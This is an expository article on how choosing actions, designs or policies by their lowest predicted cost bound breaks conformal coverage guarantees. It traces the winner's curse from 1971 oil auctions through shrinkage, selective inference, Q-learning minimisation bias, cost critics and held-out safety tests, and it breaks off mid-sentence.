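# Selection bias when a learning policy chooses actions by their predicted cost bounds

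## How choosing the lowest cost bound breaks its guarantee

Many automated systems use a model to predict the cost of each available action, add a statistical safety margin to each prediction, and take the action with the lowest total. That total is a cost bound, which the actual cost should exceed only with a small stated probability, such as 5%. Choosing the lowest bound favors actions with low costs, but it also favors actions whose bounds are low by mistake. The chosen action's cost therefore exceeds its bound more than 5% of the time, in some settings many times more often.

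Suppose a freight company books one of ten hauliers for each load. The load and its destination are the situation x, the haulier is the action a, and the final bill is the cost c, which the company learns only for the haulier it booked. A policy is a rule, possibly random, that picks an action in each situation. The company wants a policy that keeps bills low, and it wants an upper bound on each bill before the lorry leaves.

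### The margin and the average behind it

Conformal prediction supplies such bounds. It turns the past errors of any predictor into bounds or sets with a coverage guarantee, and it assumes no particular form for the distribution of the data. Alexander Gammerman, Vladimir Vovk and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s on, and Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, set out the modern theory. The split version, which needs only one fitted model, takes four steps:

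1. Fit a predictor ĉ(x, a) on one batch of records.
2. Take n other records, the calibration set, and compute for each the score sᵢ = cᵢ − ĉ(xᵢ, aᵢ), the amount by which the bill exceeded the prediction.
3. Sort the scores. The margin q is the ⌈(1−α)(n+1)⌉-th smallest, where 1 − α is the nominal level, here 95%, and the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new load, the bound on haulier a is U(x, a) = ĉ(x, a) + q.

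With 999 calibration records, the margin is the 950th smallest score. If there are fewer than 19 records, the required rank is larger than the number of scores, so the bound is infinite.

The guarantee assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them doesn't change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this assumption. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 when ranked with the 999 calibration scores, and the bill stays within the bound exactly when that rank is 950 or lower. So the bound holds with probability 950/1,000 however bad the predictor is, although a bad predictor makes q large. In general, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no two scores tie, at most 1 − α + 1/(n+1).

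This guarantee is called marginal coverage because it holds on average over the draw of the calibration set, the new load, and the haulier booked for that load, all arising as they did in the calibration records. For one fixed calibration set, the true coverage varies around 95%. With independent cases and untied scores, it follows a Beta distribution, as Angelopoulos and colleagues show, with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points at n = 999 and 2.2 points at n = 99. This variation is too small to explain the failure rates below. Coverage can also differ between kinds of load, say 99% on short trips and 85% on long ones, and still average 95%. Requiring 95% coverage in every situation is impractical because, when situations vary continuously, a method that achieves it for every possible distribution must return infinitely long intervals at least 95% of the time.

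In the old records, a dispatcher assigned hauliers by rota, without looking at ĉ. The new policy books whichever haulier has the lowest U. Because q is the same for all ten, that haulier also has the lowest prediction, so adding the margin changes no decision. But the new case no longer resembles the old ones, because its haulier was chosen for its low prediction. Choosing this way favours predictions that are too low, and those produce high scores. The new score therefore tends towards the top ranks, and the step in the proof that made all 1,000 ranks equally likely fails.

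The theorem is still correct, but the company is using it outside its assumptions. If the same rule, with the same predictor, had booked the calibration loads, exchangeability would hold and so would the 95% coverage. In *Prediction Sets for Counterfactual Decisions*, Zheng and Jin (2026) treat the mismatch between logged actions and the policy's own actions as a covariate shift, a change in the distribution of the inputs. They also rule out calibrating each haulier separately as a fix, because 95% coverage for each action on its own does not guarantee 95% coverage for the chosen action.

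### Ten actions with the same true cost

Suppose, for example, that all ten hauliers would charge the same amount c for a given load, and that the predicted bill for haulier a is ĉ(a) = c + e(a), where the errors e(a) are independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The calibration scores are then standard normal too, and with plenty of calibration data the margin settles at their 95th percentile, 1.645. The bound on haulier a is therefore c + e(a) + 1.645, which is below the true bill when e(a) is under −1.645. This happens 5% of the time for each haulier, which is the rate the calibration is designed to give.

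The company books the haulier with the lowest bound. Since the ten true bills are equal, the lowest bound is too low whenever any of the ten bounds is. All ten bounds hold with probability 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60, so the bound the company relies on fails with probability of about 40%.

The rate is 64% with 20 hauliers and 99% with 100. Each bound lies 1.645 above the true bill on average, but the lowest of ten lies only 0.11 above it on average, and the lowest of twenty lies 0.22 below it.

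More calibration data would not help. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove the general result that, for m independent new cases, all m conformal sets cover with probability at least (1 − α)ᵐ. Under mild conditions, this probability approaches (1 − α)ᵐ as the calibration set grows. For the same reason, anyone who needs all ten bounds to hold at once can do little better than the Bonferroni correction, which divides α by the number of actions.

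### What raises and lowers the rate

With independent errors, equal true costs are the worst case, because the chosen bound can fail only if at least one of the ten does. If one haulier is cheaper than the other nine by two standard deviations of the prediction error, the chosen bound still fails about 25% of the time, since the policy often picks one of the more expensive hauliers when an error makes its predicted cost too low. At four standard deviations the rate is about 6.5%, and for larger gaps it returns to 5% because the policy books the cheapest haulier whatever the errors are.

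Better predictions can make the chosen bound's failures smaller without making them less frequent. If every prediction error is halved, calibration halves the margin too, so when the actions have equal costs, the chosen bound still fails 40% of the time, though by half as much. The failure rate depends on how large the prediction error is relative to the cost gaps between actions and the noise in the outcomes.

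Choosing the lowest bound does not raise the failure rate when the errors come only from noise in the bills, because the policy cannot select on that noise. Suppose the predictions equal each haulier's expected bill exactly, and the bills scatter around that value because of traffic and fuel prices. The scores can still be standard normal and the margin 1.645, as before. But a low bound is now no more likely to be exceeded than a high one, so the failure rate stays at 5% with any number of hauliers. Nobody can use a calibration set to distinguish this company from the one that fails 40% of the time, because their scores have the same distribution.

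Most cases lie between these extremes. If prediction error and outcome noise each have variance 1, the scores have variance 2, calibration raises the margin to 1.645 × √2 = 2.326, and the lowest of ten bounds fails about 25% of the time. An error shared by all ten predictions has the same effect as outcome noise, because it shifts every bound equally without changing their order. If half of the prediction error's variance is common to all ten hauliers and the outcomes have no noise, the failure rate is again about 25%.

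| Actions, all with the same expected cost | Failure of the lowest bound, prediction error only | Failure of the lowest bound, equal prediction error and outcome noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 25% |
| 20 | 64% | 34% |
| 100 | 99% | 56% |

The errors of real predictors are rarely independent normal draws. Some come from a model too simple for the data, others from regularisation, the deliberate shrinking of estimates where data are thin, and both kinds can persist from one sample to the next. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) simulates the placement of refugees in cities under conditions where no assignment could beat a random one. Evaluating new policies the usual way, by filling in the unobserved outcomes with a predictive model, still gave estimated employment gains of around 60%. The paper also shows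 that training a second model on separate data for the evaluation does not reliably remove the bias. The study measured inflated averages, not failed bounds, but both occur because optimisation picks out the options whose predictions are too favourable.

The coverage a policy loses in practice varies considerably. Zheng and Jin tested a method that builds one prediction set per case, ignoring that the outcome depends on the action, and then chooses the action with the best worst case. In a simulation with three actions, its coverage fell only slightly below target. On data from a real marketing experiment with 64,000 customers, where the choice was whether to send an email, coverage was above target. Two or three actions leave little room for selection bias. Even in the equal-cost example, where the conditions all make failure more likely, the chosen bound fails 14% of the time with three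 actions.

### Selecting cases, and filtering by a budget

A company with a single haulier can have the same problem if it accepts a load only when the bound on the bill is under a budget. It is then selecting among loads, and the accepted ones disproportionately have bounds that are too low. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the example of drug candidates that advance to further study only if their predicted effect passes a threshold. The prediction intervals can cover at the nominal rate over all candidates but well below it among those that pass. *Online selective conformal inference* (2025) illustrates the same problem with a two-class classifier whose error rate is acceptable over all examples but unacceptably high among the selected ones.

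At most 5% of all loads are both accepted and in breach of their bound, so the failure rate among accepted loads is at most 5% divided by the share accepted. If a company accepts one load in five, up to 25% of its accepted bills could exceed their bounds; if it accepts one in twenty, all of them could. When the company instead chooses among ten hauliers, the 5% limit no longer applies, and it acts on a failed bound for 40% of all loads. Methods that aim for coverage among the selected cases, called selection-conditional coverage, therefore address a different quantity from methods that protect a choice among actions.

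Many policies discard every action whose bound exceeds the budget and take the one with the highest reward among the rest, for instance the fastest haulier. The filter still favours bounds that are too low, even though speed has nothing to do with errors in the predicted bill. If the ten hauliers with equal bills all have a true bill just above the budget, each passes the filter only if its bound has failed, which has probability 5%. At least one of the ten passes with probability 40%, and the company then goes over budget whichever of those it books.

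If reward and error are related, matters can get worse still. Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*, study optimisers that search for the best design subject to a learned constraint, with the same signed error and the same margin as above. They construct a case in which marginal coverage is exact and tells one nothing at all about the chosen design. In the terms used here:

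- A design is a point (u, v) in the unit square. Its true cost is u + v − 1, its predicted cost is v − 1, and the budget is zero.
- The prediction error is therefore u. Random designs spread it evenly between 0 and 1, so a margin q of about 0.95 covers 95% of them.
- Every objective rewards a large v, which sends the optimiser to the edge v = 1 − q, where the bound just meets the budget. Some objectives also favour a small u, others a large one.
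- A taste for small u leads to the corner (0, 1 − q), with true cost −q, safely within budget. A taste for large u leads to (1, 1 − q), with true cost 1 − q, which is over it.

The share of budget violations therefore equals the share of objectives that favour a large u, which can be anywhere from 0 to 100%. Raising the nominal level lowers the edge slightly but does not change the share of violations.

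Thind and colleagues found something close to this constructed case in engineering simulations of a membrane reactor, a chemical plant and a water network. Without any margin, the optimiser's designs violated the true constraint for 48.8%, 36.6% and 50.7% of the objectives. With a 90% conformal margin, they still violated it for 48.5%, 35.2% and 48.5%. On random inputs, the same margins had 89% to 94% coverage. In a second experiment, on the reactor and the chemical plant, coverage at the chosen designs fell as low as 17%.

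In almost every run, the chosen designs had lower coverage than random designs equally close to the edge of the permitted region, by 12 to 70 percentage points. This points to the optimiser's choice as the cause, rather than poor predictions near the edge, where optimisers end up. When the target coverage was raised from 90% to 99%, the designs chosen with one type of predictor were covered, but their objective values were 20% to 26% worse. With the other type, a neural network, coverage still fell short.

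Here, unlike when the company just took the lowest bound, the margin affects the choice. It decides which designs pass the filter, so the choice depends on the calibration data as well as on the predictor. The earlier paper *Conformal Mixed-Integer Constraint Learning with Feasibility Guarantees* (2025) obtains a guarantee for designs that pass by assuming that passing the filter and being covered are independent, given whether a design is truly feasible. This assumption is hard to accept because an infeasible design can pass only if its bound has failed, so no infeasible design can both pass and be covered.

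### Selecting a policy or an update

Selection can also happen before any load arrives. Suppose the company's engineers have twenty candidate versions of the booking software, and each would break the budget on 10% of loads. They test each version on its own sample of 100 loads and will deploy one that breaks the budget on 5% or fewer. Each version has a 6% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of the twenty passes is about 70%. The deployed version's test result understates its risk, even though each of the twenty tests was unbiased. A team that retrains its policy every month and keeps whichever update tests best repeats this selection each time.

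Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe this problem for an agent that already has a safe policy, meaning one whose risk is known to be acceptable. Data from the safe policy, suitably reweighted, give an estimate of the risk of every candidate. Deploying the most ambitious candidate that still looks safe favours candidates whose estimates are too low. Earlier conformal methods have the same problem. They can give valid prediction sets for the actions of any policy fixed in advance, but using those sets to choose a policy makes the policy depend on the calibration data in a way the guarantee does not allow for, and the coverage is lost. The same can happen with a single case and no policy. Hegazy, Aolaritei and colleagues (2025), in *Valid Selection among Conformal Sets*, point out that an analyst who computes several valid conformal sets and reports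 the smallest may end up with one that no longer covers at its nominal level.

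## The winner's curse in auctions, statistics and reinforcement learning, 1971 to 2026

In 1971 Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, tried to explain why the industry had earned so little from its drilling leases in the Gulf of Mexico. Their paper, *Competitive Bidding in High-Risk Situations*, attributes the poor returns to the sealed-bid auctions in which companies bought the leases. The oil under a tract is worth roughly the same to every bidder, but nobody knows how much is there, so each company bids on its own geologists' estimate. Even when the estimates are right on average, the highest is usually too high, and the company that made it wins the tract. This effect is now called the winner's curse. The engineers advised companies to bid lower when they faced more rivals, which goes against most people's instinct in an auction.

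The winner can overpay even when bidders underestimate the prize on average. Thaler (1988) describes an experiment with 48 sealed-bid auctions for jars of coins and other small objects, each jar worth $8. The average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Similarly, a cost predictor that overestimates on average can still underestimate the cost of the action a policy chooses, because the policy chooses the action with the lowest prediction.

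### The optimizer's curse

A company that only compares its own estimates gets the same bias, even with no rivals. In *The Optimizer's Curse*, Smith and Winkler (2006) study a decision-maker who estimates the value of several options and takes the one with the best estimate. An option's true value is the figure that an analysis with unlimited time and money would reach, and the estimate is the result of a more limited analysis, such as a $50,000 consulting study. They assume that the estimates are unbiased, so that each option's error averages zero whatever the true values are. They prove that the chosen option's estimate is, on average, either too favourable or exactly right.

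Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Turned round for costs, it goes as follows. Let a be the haulier with the lowest predicted bill ĉ, and let b be the haulier whose true bill c is lowest. Then

ĉ(a) − c(a) ≤ ĉ(a) − c(b) ≤ ĉ(b) − c(b).

The first step holds because b's true bill is no higher than a's, and the second because a has the lowest prediction. Since b was fixed before anyone made a prediction, the error on the right averages zero. The error on the left, for the haulier the company books, therefore averages zero or less. The argument doesn't require the errors to be independent, equally large, or follow a particular distribution.

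The bias grows with the number of options and the spread of the errors in their estimates. Smith and Winkler call it the expected disappointment and calculate it for options with equal true values and independent normal errors. In standard deviations of the estimates, it is 0.56 with two options, 0.85 with three, 1.16 with five and 1.54 with ten. With thirty it is about 2, according to a textbook passage quoted in Luke Muehlhauser's essay *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*. The figure for ten explains why the lowest bound in the haulier example is only 0.11 above the true bill on average. The conformal margin adds 1.645 to each prediction, and choosing the lowest bound lowers the result by an average of 1.54.

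Correlation between the errors also changes the figure. Suppose two options are equally good, and each estimate is too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. If the errors are independent, a decision-maker who picks the option with the higher estimate will pick one that is overestimated 75% of the time. If the errors always have the same sign, the chosen estimate is too high only half the time and the bias vanishes. If they always have opposite signs, the chosen option is always worse than its estimate.

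When the options differ in true value, the best one is easier to identify and the bias shrinks, though more slowly than the 2006 paper reported. Smith and Winkler (2007) published a correction after a reader pointed out a mistake in the simulation. The table gives their results for three options with evenly spaced true values, again in standard deviations of the estimates.

| Spacing of true values | Chance of choosing the best option | Disappointment as published in 2006 | Disappointment as corrected in 2007 |
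|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.22 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.00 | 0.07 |

The old figures match, to within rounding, the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the best option. Disappointment is the gap between the winning estimate and the value of the chosen option, and it is larger because the chosen option is sometimes not the best. At a spacing of 1, the winning estimate exceeds the best option's value by 0.22, and wrong choices add another 0.32 to the disappointment. Both gaps matter for a policy, because whether a cost bound is broken depends on the action taken, while the standard inequality in reinforcement learning compares the estimate with the value of the best available action.

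### Shrinkage and what it demands of the prior

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate with a measured amount of scepticism. The decision-maker first writes down a prior, a probability distribution for the true values before the study. Bayes' rule then combines the prior with the estimates. If the prior is normal with mean m and variance τ², and an estimate V has error variance σ², the revised estimate is

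m + (V − m) × τ²/(τ² + σ²).

This pulls every estimate towards m, and pulls the noisier ones more. When the decision-maker then chooses by the revised estimates, the expected disappointment is zero, because each revised estimate is the average true value over all the situations that would have produced the same data. The choice depends only on those data, so learning which option was chosen adds no information.

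If all options have the same prior and precision, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the company books the same haulier but expects a more realistic bill. If the precision differs, the order can change. Suppose bills on a route average €1,000 with a standard deviation of €100. One haulier has a predicted bill of €900 with an error of €50, and another has a predicted bill of €870 with an error of €150. The revised estimates are €920 and €960, so the company should book the first haulier, even though its predicted bill was higher. Andrew Gelman recalls in a blog post, *The optimizer's curse* (2026), that a paper he co-wrote reached a similar hierarchical Bayesian solution a year after Smith and Winkler. Other researchers have cited that paper three times in 20 years.

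Philip Dawid gave a general Bayesian argument in 1994 that a correct posterior distribution needs no correction for selection. The posterior already takes all the data into account, so it is the same whether the analyst picked the option in advance or because it looked best. Senn's *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (2008) illustrates this with simulated drug tests. Each run draws ten true effects from a standard normal prior and adds errors with variance 4, so each unit of observed effect should correspond to 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 units of true effect. Senn picked a drug at random in 500 runs and the drug with the best result in another 500. The fitted slopes were 0.19 for the random picks and 0.20 for the winners. The winners had higher observed results, but a given result predicted about the same true effect in both groups.

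That simulation draws the true effects from the same prior the analysis uses. In practice the analyst has to supply a prior, and Ben-Haim asks where it should come from. Senn shows how much the result can depend on it. Suppose the best drug has an observed effect of 3, the others average 1, and the error variance is half the prior variance. If the true effects are independent draws from a known prior, the best drug's revised effect is 2, however many drugs the laboratory tested. But drugs tested together often belong to one chemical class and share a class average. The revised effect then depends on how the prior variance divides between differences among classes and differences within them, which doesn't matter when there is only one drug. By Senn's formula, with 100 drugs the revised effect is about 1.0 if all the variance lies between classes, 2.0 if half does, and 2.2 if a quarter does.

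A vague prior doesn't avoid the problem. As τ² grows, the shrinkage factor approaches 1 and the revised estimate approaches the raw estimate. Using such a prior means assuming that the options differ enormously, so that the best-looking one is almost certainly the best. If the ten options are in fact equal, the analyst faces the full disappointment of 1.54. Senn (2012), in *A Paradox of Prior Probabilities*, describes priors of this kind as "infinitely informative about themselves".

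Many applied researchers estimate the prior from the same data, which is called empirical Bayes. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey (2021), in *Inference on Winners*, tested it in simulations based on estimates of economic mobility in the neighbourhoods of the 50 largest US commuting zones. Picking the top third of neighbourhoods by raw estimate caused severe bias in many zones, which empirical Bayes reduced but did not remove. Empirical Bayes corrects the bias fully when the true effects follow the normal distribution that the method assumes, but generally not otherwise. *Breaking the Winner’s Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2025) loosens this assumption for online experiments by giving each experiment its own shrinkage factor, although these factors also need a prior.

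### Intervals for a selected winner

Andrews and colleagues also build intervals, without using a prior, for the true effect of whichever treatment had the best estimate. They assume normal estimation errors with known variances and covariances, which is approximately true in large experiments. In their simulations with 2, 10 and 50 treatments, the usual 95% interval, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, contained the true effect reasonably close to 95% of the time with two treatments, but could do so far less often with ten or fifty. The shortfall disappears when one treatment is clearly the best.

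When the treatments are equally good and their errors are independent, the coverage is easy to calculate, because the selected treatment's interval contains the true value exactly when the largest error is between −1.96 and 1.96 standard errors. The table also gives the coverage of a one-sided 95% bound, the kind used for costs, and the half-width required for all the intervals to hold at once.

| Equally good treatments | Coverage of the usual two-sided interval | Coverage of a one-sided 95% bound | Half-width for all intervals to hold at once, in standard errors |
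|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 95% | 90% | 2.24 |
| 10 | 78% | 60% | 2.80 |
| 50 | 28% | 8% | 3.28 |

With two treatments of equal precision, selection does not reduce the coverage of the two-sided interval, because it makes overestimates more common and underestimates rarer by the same amount. The changes do not cancel for a one-sided bound, which can miss in only one direction, so coverage figures for two-sided intervals understate the risk to a policy that relies on cost bounds.

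The first of their three constructions, the conditional interval, uses the distribution of the winner's estimate given that it won. Suppose treatment 1 beat treatment 2, whose estimate was x₂. Treatment 1 had to score above x₂ to win, so its estimate, given that it won, follows a normal distribution cut off below x₂. The conditional interval contains every true effect for which the observed estimate falls outside the top and bottom 2.5% of that distribution. Among the cases where a given treatment wins, the interval covers its true effect 95% of the time. When the runner-up is three standard errors behind, the lower end is 2.04 standard errors below the estimate, close to the usual 1.96. When the runner-up is only a tenth of a standard error behind, the lower end is about 37 standard errors below. A very poor treatment that won by a fluke would be expected to score barely above the cut-off,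 so the data can't rule out such a treatment.

Projection is simpler. The analyst widens all the intervals until they hold simultaneously, using the half-widths in the table, and reports the one for the winner. Coverage is then at least 95% on average over the possible winners, but the interval is wide even when it was always clear which treatment would win. In the simulations, the conditional interval had a shorter median length than the projection interval once the best treatment led by more than about four standard errors.

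The hybrid interval combines projection with conditioning. It starts from a cautious projection interval, at the 99.5% level by default, and conditions both on which treatment won and on the true effect lying inside that interval. This caps its length and keeps average coverage between 95% and about 95.5%. With 50 treatments, its median length was below that of the projection interval at every gap tested. Neither interval is guaranteed to maintain its coverage for a particular winner. If a poor treatment rarely wins, both intervals can miss its true effect almost every time it does. This matters to an agency that acts only when a new treatment beats the current one. Analysts who report several winners often aim instead to control the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true effect.

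Andrews and colleagues tested these intervals on data from a fundraising experiment. For that study, published in 2007, Karlan and List sent letters to 50,083 past donors to a political charity, using 36 versions of an offer to match donations and one plain control letter. The best version raised $1.52 per letter, with a usual interval of $0.83 to $2.20. Andrews and colleagues resampled the data 10,000 times, picking the best version each time. The winning estimate was too high in practically every run, by a median of $0.61, but the usual interval was wide enough to contain the true value 92% of the time. Among the 12 most frequent winners, its coverage fell as low as 65% when one of the weaker versions won. The conditional and hybrid intervals contained the true value 97% of the time, and the projection interval almost always did.

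On the original data, the conditional interval runs from −$47.66 to $1.42 before it is trimmed at zero, since a letter can't raise a negative amount. The hybrid interval runs from $0.19 to $1.47, with a point estimate of $0.20. That estimate is hard to believe, because the control letter raised $0.81 and the matching offers raised $0.92 on average. The second-best version had raised $1.51, one cent less than the winner, and conditioning changes the estimate most when the top two are nearly tied. Shrinkage would have moved the estimate towards the other versions' average, but this method uses no prior and so doesn't shrink the estimate.

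Tijana Zrnic and William Fithian introduced the zoom correction in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse* (2024). It adapts to the amount of selection bias. The interval is wide when many candidates could have won and approaches the usual one when a single candidate is far ahead. The method allows any dependence between the candidates and does not require a normal model. None of these corrections is always the most accurate. In *Valuing Winners*, Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026) compared several estimators for online experiments and found that the uncorrected estimate was best when treatments differed widely. Cross-fitting, which means choosing on one part of the data, estimating on the rest, and then swapping the parts, was best when treatments were similar.

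All of this work concerns the average effect of one option, chosen once from a list, whereas a policy makes a new choice for every load and the company wants a bound on that load's bill. The company would also need to know how the prediction errors for ten hauliers vary together on a single load, but the old records contain only one haulier's bill per load.

### Minimisation bias in reinforcement learning

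In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from the consequences of its actions, the winner's curse affects the training itself. Q-learning, a standard method, keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting well from then on. After each step it moves this estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. The discount γ is below 1, so later rewards count for less. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz pointed out in 1993 that the highest of several noisy estimates is too high on average. With m equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −ε and ε, the target is too high by an average of γε(m − 1)/(m + 1).

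For an agent that learns costs and minimises them, the bias has the opposite sign:

E[min(Q + noise)] ≤ min Q.

The smallest noisy estimate can't exceed the noisy estimate of the action that is truly cheapest, and that action's noise averages zero.

The error then spreads, because each estimate goes into the targets for earlier states. Suppose that ten actions are equally costly in every state, that each backup (an update from the next state's estimates) adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 1, and that the discount factor γ is 0.9. The lowest of ten noisy estimates is 1.54 too low on average. If the estimates were already too low by b, the new ones are too low by 0.9 × (b + 1.54). Starting from no bias, the shortfall is 1.4 after one round of backups, 2.6 after two and 9.0 after ten. It settles at 0.9 × 1.54/0.1, or about 14 noise standard deviations. If γ were 0.99, it would settle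 near 152.

In most training, the bias is smaller than in this example because small learning steps average over many noisy targets, errors common to all actions don't affect which one has the lowest estimated cost, and real actions are seldom all equal. But a cost budget makes the agent more sensitive to whatever bias is left. If an agent only maximises reward, overestimating every action by the same amount doesn't change its choice, whereas an agent with a budget compares its estimated cost with a fixed limit, so a uniform underestimate lets it exceed that limit.

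Double Q-learning, which Hado van Hasselt proposed in 2010, reduces the bias by training two sets of estimates on different experience. One set picks the action and the other supplies its value. If the first set picks an action because it underestimated the cost, the second set is no more likely than usual to underestimate it too, so with ten equal actions the bias disappears. With unequal actions, the first set sometimes picks one with a higher true cost, and the second set's estimate is then, on average, above the true minimum. Any remaining bias is therefore upward, which is safer for costs than a downward bias.

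The remedy works less well in actor-critic methods, where an actor network chooses actions and a critic network predicts their value. According to *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the actor changes so slowly that the two sets of estimates stay too similar. Later methods train two or more critics and use the least favourable prediction, as ensemble cost critics do.

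### Cost critics measured against real episodes

When the agent is over its budget, actor-critic methods for constrained problems train the actor to lower the critic's predicted cost, often without taking an explicit minimum. Some of the reduction comes from actions with lower true cost, and some from actions whose cost the critic underestimates. Gao and colleagues adapt an earlier argument about rewards to show that a small enough update leaves the predicted cost too low under the new actor, provided that the critic did not already overestimate on average.

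The researchers looked for this bias in two widely used methods. Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) limits how far each update may move the policy and keeps the predicted cost within a set limit. PID Lagrangian penalizes cost and uses a feedback controller to adjust the penalty weight, raising it when the agent exceeds the limit. At various points in training, the researchers compared the critic's prediction with the current policy's actual discounted cost, averaged over 1,000 episodes. The critics' predictions were too low across the environments tested. The researchers plot the gap over the course of training and describe it as consistent and significant, but give no average figure.

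To correct the critic's cost predictions, Memory-driven Intrinsic Cost Estimation (MICE) stores states in which the agent recently incurred a cost. When the agent comes near one of these states again, MICE adds an extra cost to the critic's training target. This extra cost grows with the current state's similarity to the ten nearest stored states. MICE gives it more weight when the critic has been underestimating costs and less when it has been overestimating them, judging by the costs along recently sampled trajectories.

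Gao and colleagues tested MICE on four navigation tasks with hazards or boundaries and four simulated running tasks with a speed limit. They ran each method with six random seeds for ten million steps per run, with a cost budget of 25. The critic's bias moved close to zero. On the navigation tasks, violations fell substantially, and rewards were similar to or better than those of the other methods. On the running tasks, MICE stayed within budget throughout training, matched two methods designed for zero violations, and earned more reward than either. The convergence proof covers a much narrower case than these experiments. It assumes a finite problem, a lookup table in place of a neural network, and infinitely many visits to every state and action.

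The results show that the bias exists and that a method that removes it also reduces violations, but they don't isolate the bias as the cause. MICE raises the predicted cost, but it also gives the agent a memory of where trouble occurred, which CPO and PID Lagrangian lack. Replacing the memory-based cost with constants of 3, 5 and 15 lowered rewards, and the constant 5 led to more violations than the constant 3. Extra caution alone therefore does not explain the success of MICE. The additional violations at 5 also count against the simplest causal explanation, that violations fall as the predicted cost rises.

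More plausibly, underestimates are harmful in high-cost states, where MICE concentrates its correction. Results from a critic based on TD3, an established method with paired critics, are consistent with this. That critic corrected the bias less accurately, and its agent kept to the budget less well. A cleaner experiment would give two agents the same information, change only the bias of one agent's critic, and count each agent's violations.

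It is also unclear how much of the measured gap comes from selection. Costs in these tasks are zero or positive, so a critic that starts near zero underestimates them until training corrects it. According to the paper's appendix, random starting values are also likely to be too low in high-cost regions. This initial underestimation and selection by a minimising actor would both produce a negative gap early in training, and comparing predictions with episode averages can't separate the two effects.

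### Errors that experience corrects

An agent that learns while it acts has some protection against underestimating costs, but not against overestimating them. If it underestimates an action's cost, it tries the action, observes the real cost and raises its estimate. It avoids actions whose costs it overestimates, so it never collects the evidence that would lower those estimates.

Suppose the freight company sends the same load every week, all ten hauliers would charge the same fixed bill, and the initial prediction errors are standard normal as before. Each week the company books the haulier with the lowest bound, then replaces that haulier's prediction with the actual bill. The first prediction it acts on is 1.54 too low on average, the second 1.00 and the third 0.66. After about five weeks it has tried every haulier whose bill it had underestimated, and it stays with one whose price it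 now knows. Over the whole period, a bill exceeds its bound 0.5 times on average, because each haulier has a 5% chance of starting with a bound that is too low and can exceed it only once. If the company never updated its predictions, it would book the same haulier every week, with a 40% chance that the bill exceeded the bound every time.

The other five or so predictions stay too high, by 0.8 on average, as long as the company follows this rule. This costs the company nothing if all the hauliers' bills are equal, but if one of the untried hauliers were cheaper, the company would keep overpaying without finding out. Noise in the bills can cause the same problem later, when one unusually expensive trip leads the company to avoid a good haulier.

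This asymmetry is convenient for safety because the errors that persist are overestimates of cost, which make the agent cautious. Gao and colleagues accept some overestimation in high-cost regions because it discourages the agent from going there. But to correct an underestimate, the agent must incur the cost it failed to predict. That may be tolerable when the cost is a freight bill, but much less so when it is a collision. Correction can also lag behind selection, because an agent in a large environment keeps reaching new states, and each update to the actor can steer the agent toward new underestimates while the critic is still learning about the old ones.

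An offline learner, which trains on a fixed set of records, corrects neither error. When it underestimates the cost of an action that rarely appears in the records, the minimum in the next backup selects the underestimate and passes it to earlier states, and the learner gets no new outcomes that could correct it. The freight company has this problem when it fits a booking policy to the dispatcher's old records.

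## Held-out tests, simultaneous bounds and pessimism, 2015 to 2022

An offline learner can't correct its errors by acting on its predictions, but it can hold out some of its records to test the policy it chooses. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) applies this idea to reinforcement learning. The user sets a minimum acceptable performance, such as the current policy's estimated performance, and an error rate δ, such as 5%. The method returns either a new policy or "No Solution Found", and the chance that it returns a policy that performs below the minimum is at most δ.

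### One test on separate data

If a search tests two policies on the same records and returns whichever passes, its error rate can be as high as 2δ, and most searches consider far more than two. The method therefore uses a fifth of the records for the search, which may try any number of policies but proposes only one candidate. It then tests that candidate once on the other four fifths. Because the search did not use the test records, it could not have picked the candidate for doing well on them, so an ordinary bound for a single policy applies.

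The test records come from the old policy, so the method reweights them by importance sampling. It multiplies each recorded outcome by the probability of the recorded actions under the new policy, divided by their probability under the old one. If the freight company's rota gives each haulier a tenth of the loads, a record has weight 10 when the new policy would have booked the same haulier and 0 otherwise. Of 1,000 records, 800 go to the test, and only about 80 of those have nonzero weight.

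The amount of data needed also depends on the bound. A concentration inequality, which relies on no approximation, needed 900 recorded episodes to certify an improvement on Mountain Car, a standard control problem. A bootstrap bound, which is only approximately valid, needed as few as 50.

Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, extended the design to any constraint that a user can measure. They named such algorithms Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. Let g(θ) measure the undesirable behaviour of a solution θ, with values above zero unacceptable, and let a(D) be the solution that algorithm a returns from data D. A Seldonian algorithm must satisfy

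Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ.

The probability is over the draw of the data. In a typical version, the search uses a fifth of the data, D₁, and the safety test uses the rest, D₂. The candidate passes if

mean of g on D₂ + t × s/√|D₂| ≤ 0,

where s is the standard deviation of the measurements, |D₂| is their number, and t is about 1.645 for a 95% test on a large sample.

The search should propose something that will pass, so it predicts the test result from D₁. This prediction suffers from the winner's curse, so Thomas and colleagues double its margin and require

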